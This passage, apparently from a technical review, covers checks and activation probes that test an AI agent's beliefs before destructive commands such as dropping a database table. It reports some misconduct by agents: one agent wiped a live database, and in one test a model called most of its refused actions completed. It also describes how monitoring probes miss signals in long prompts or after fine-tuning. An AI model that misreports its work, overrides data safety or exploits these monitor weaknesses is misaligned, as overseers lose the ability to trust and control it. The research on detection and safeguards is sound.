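| Check only after an alarm | $40 | $47 |

Both columns overstate how well the probe works. It can detect a damaged backup only if the model's input contained some sign of the damage, such as a warning in the output of the backup command. It will also tend to overlook a missing backup when the model represents the file as existing, which is when a careful agent is most likely to issue the drop.

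### Choosing which facts to check

Some agents can afford only a few checks, for example because each one takes the place of an action. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built a system called EnvProbe for this situation. Its "probes" are queries to the environment, not classifiers. The agent keeps a written list of facts, and before each action EnvProbe gives every fact $i$ a score:

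$$\rho_i = c_i + d_i + s_i + u_i$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The term $c_i$ is the fact's importance to the task, and $d_i$ measures how directly the next action depends on the fact. The term $s_i$ grows with the time since the last check and reaches 1 after ten steps, and $u_i$ is the agent's stated uncertainty. If the highest score passes a threshold and the budget allows, the agent checks that fact, corrects its list and plans again.

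At step 31, the backup might score 1 each for importance, dependency and time, and 0.05 for uncertainty, a total of 3.05. The location of a log file might score 0.2, 0, 1 and 0.6, in the same order, a total of 1.8. EnvProbe would check the backup, while an agent guided only by its own uncertainty would check the log file.

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini in simulators, where they knew the true state. In a task with tools that depend on one another, 43.1% of the agent's listed facts were right at the end with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when the agent checked at regular intervals. On tasks about locations and routes, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

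| Score | Facts right at the end |
|---|---|
| All four terms | 43.1% |
| Without importance | 27.1% |
| Without dependency | 31.0% |
| Without time since the last check | 40.5% |
| Without stated uncertainty | 48.8% |
| Importance and dependency only | 49.1% |

The agent's stated uncertainty was a poor guide to which facts were wrong. But removing it cut the share of completed tasks from 20.5% to 8.2%, probably because the agent spent more of its steps on checks. In another comparison on locations and routes, agents that never checked got 38.7% of facts right, more than EnvProbe's 34.1%. The two figures may come from different sets of runs, but they leave some doubt about whether checking helped there.

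A probe on the model's activations might measure uncertainty better than the agent's own statement does, though Song and Cai did not test this. The harness can run a query as simple as a file check itself, without using one of the agent's steps, so it has little need to decide whether to run one.

### Checks and records outside the model

When checks are fast, a developer can skip the decoding and run them before every command. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents. It parses each command, lists what the command needs, such as a file or an installed package, and looks for those things without changing anything. On 2,508 commands from failed runs, it caught 72% of the commands with a false precondition, and 94% of its alarms were correct. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds. The best of three language models that judged the same commands took about 18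 seconds and caught 53%, and 69% of its alarms were correct.

Most of these commands would have failed with an error anyway, so the main benefit was speed. Agents finished 79 affected tasks in 15.8% less time. StateMirror takes its preconditions from the command and any script it runs, and most of its misses came from requirements it failed to extract. Nothing in a command to drop a table refers to a backup, so StateMirror wouldn't flag a missing backup unless somebody added a rule requiring one.

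Such rules can be effective. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), a gate blocked any change to the data until the agent had recorded a required verification. None of 467 changes went through before that verification, compared with 4.3% without the gate, and the agent completed about as many tasks with the gate as without it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that similar gates, which read a database before the agent changes it, also prevented some silent errors in airline customer service.

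A check can still fail if the state changes between the check and the command. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested 16 database operations while another program changed the data. When they forced a change into that gap, 45.5% of the operations were unsafe, the same as with no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% were unsafe. No operation was unsafe when the database tested the declared conditions as part of the write, which took a median of 0.19 milliseconds.

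The migration agent's backup is a file outside the database, so the database can't test for it in the same way. The harness could first move the backup to a folder that the agent can't delete from. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as deleting an item that another job had just started to use, and the conditions blocked none of them.

A simpler guard blocks a write whenever the record has changed since the agent read it. This guard needs no list of conditions, but it blocked 80% of the writes where the change was harmless or irrelevant. It also has to use the version number that the harness recorded. When it used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models often wrote the wrong number.

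A state record outside the model can provide similar protection for facts about the agent's own work. Zhang and colleagues built a gate that refuses actions that contradict such a record. The record lists a step as done only if there is a receipt for it. On an airline customer service benchmark, a gate of this type raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted the forbidden actions.

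The gate lowered success when the record couldn't show whether an action was correct. In one test, the agent had to recognize from ordinary text when a task was due. A gate that enforced another model's judgement of when the task was due refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were correct. Qwen3.6-35B's success fell from 63% to 55%. Showing the agent the record without refusing any actions raised success to 72%.

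An agent needs to know why its action was blocked. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations in cases where no retry was safe. When the harness reported only that the record had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy, the models retried 48% of the time. They retried 5% of the time when it reported a failed precondition and the current state, and 1.6% when it also named the condition. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the refusal notice by one turn, Qwen3.6-35B reported 70 of 86 refused actions as completed, compared with none of 89 when the notice was immediate.

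These results strongly support using external checks alone. A direct check reads the environment, so it catches an agent that represents a fact wrongly, which a state probe can't do by itself. A direct check also needs no activations, training data or threshold. Mistaken refusals usually do little harm. An agent can recover from a blocked command but may not be able to undo a wrong one that ran without an error (*Look Before You Leap*, 2026).

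### Running a probe in practice

Running a probe takes very little extra computation for a provider or anyone else who can read the model's activations. Gao found that capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to single requests and 0.067% to batches of eight. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself needs about 54 billion, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter.

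Companies already use such probes on a large scale, but to detect misuse rather than factual mistakes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google DeepMind runs on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that does the same job. When the probe passed only its uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

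Anthropic has also moved to probes. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first classifiers for harmful requests added 23.7% to the compute used for inference. The next version screens all traffic with a linear probe and sends only flagged cases to a classifier that uses more compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found smaller savings from this arrangement, which typically gave equal performance with a half to a third of the compute.

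A developer has to choose which layer of the model to read and when. In Goel and colleagues' tests, the best layer for reading the last token was between 39% and 64% of the way through the model, so a layer that works well in one model may not suit another. The best time to read is also uncertain, because an early reading leaves more time to respond, but the agent's preferred action may still change.

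A monitor can miss a signal in a long context. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attack requests but 99% of those inside very long prompts, where a few relevant tokens barely affect the average. A probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average missed only 3%. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. The same problem could arise with an agent that has made hundreds of tool calls.

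Probes can also stop working after a model update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, then changed the models and kept the probes fixed. Storing the models' weights at lower precision reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference between the two kinds of change. The information a probe detects usually survives fine-tuning but moves to a different direction in the activations. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 affected cases by realigning the activations, without new labelled examples. A developer should therefore retest a probe after every fine-tuning, but may not have to retrain it from scratch.

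Training a state probe requires examples where the true state is known. A simulator provides the true state automatically, but on a real server somebody has to check it. The facts that are easiest to label are therefore often ones the harness could check directly before each command. A probe makes more sense when a developer can check enough examples to train it but can't run the check every time. For example, restoring a few hundred backups to label training examples could take less work than restoring every backup from then on.

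The alarm threshold should depend on the command. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare, but when the command drops a database table, a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Destructive commands may also be too rare to provide enough data to set a threshold. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent safe cases, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below even 10%, so the monitor had no usable threshold and raised no alarms.

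### What decoding can add

External checks miss conditions that nobody wrote down, and decoding might help developers find some of them. Developers could question copies of an agent about what its plan relies on, or decode its activations before many different commands, and turn the assumptions that keep appearing into ordinary checks. This would work only for assumptions the model represents, and an agent that doesn't know a tool empties a database may not represent the danger.

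A decoded state could also expose a mistake in a command that breaks no rule. A rule against wiping live databases would have prevented the July 2026 incident, in which an agent wiped one. But users sometimes want to wipe a live database, for example when they retire a service, and the command looks the same either way. If the company's records list the database as live and the model represents it as a test database, the mismatch is a reason for the harness to stop and ask the user, even if the rules allow the command.

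When a check finds a problem, the decoded state can help the harness choose a response. If the backup is missing but the model represents it as existing, the agent has probably lost track of it, so the harness can report the missing file and let the agent make a new backup. If the model represents the backup as gone, the agent may have overlooked that fact, or it may value finishing the migration more than keeping the data recoverable. A reminder could be enough to correct an oversight but not to change the agent's priorities, so a person should review the command before the agent continues.
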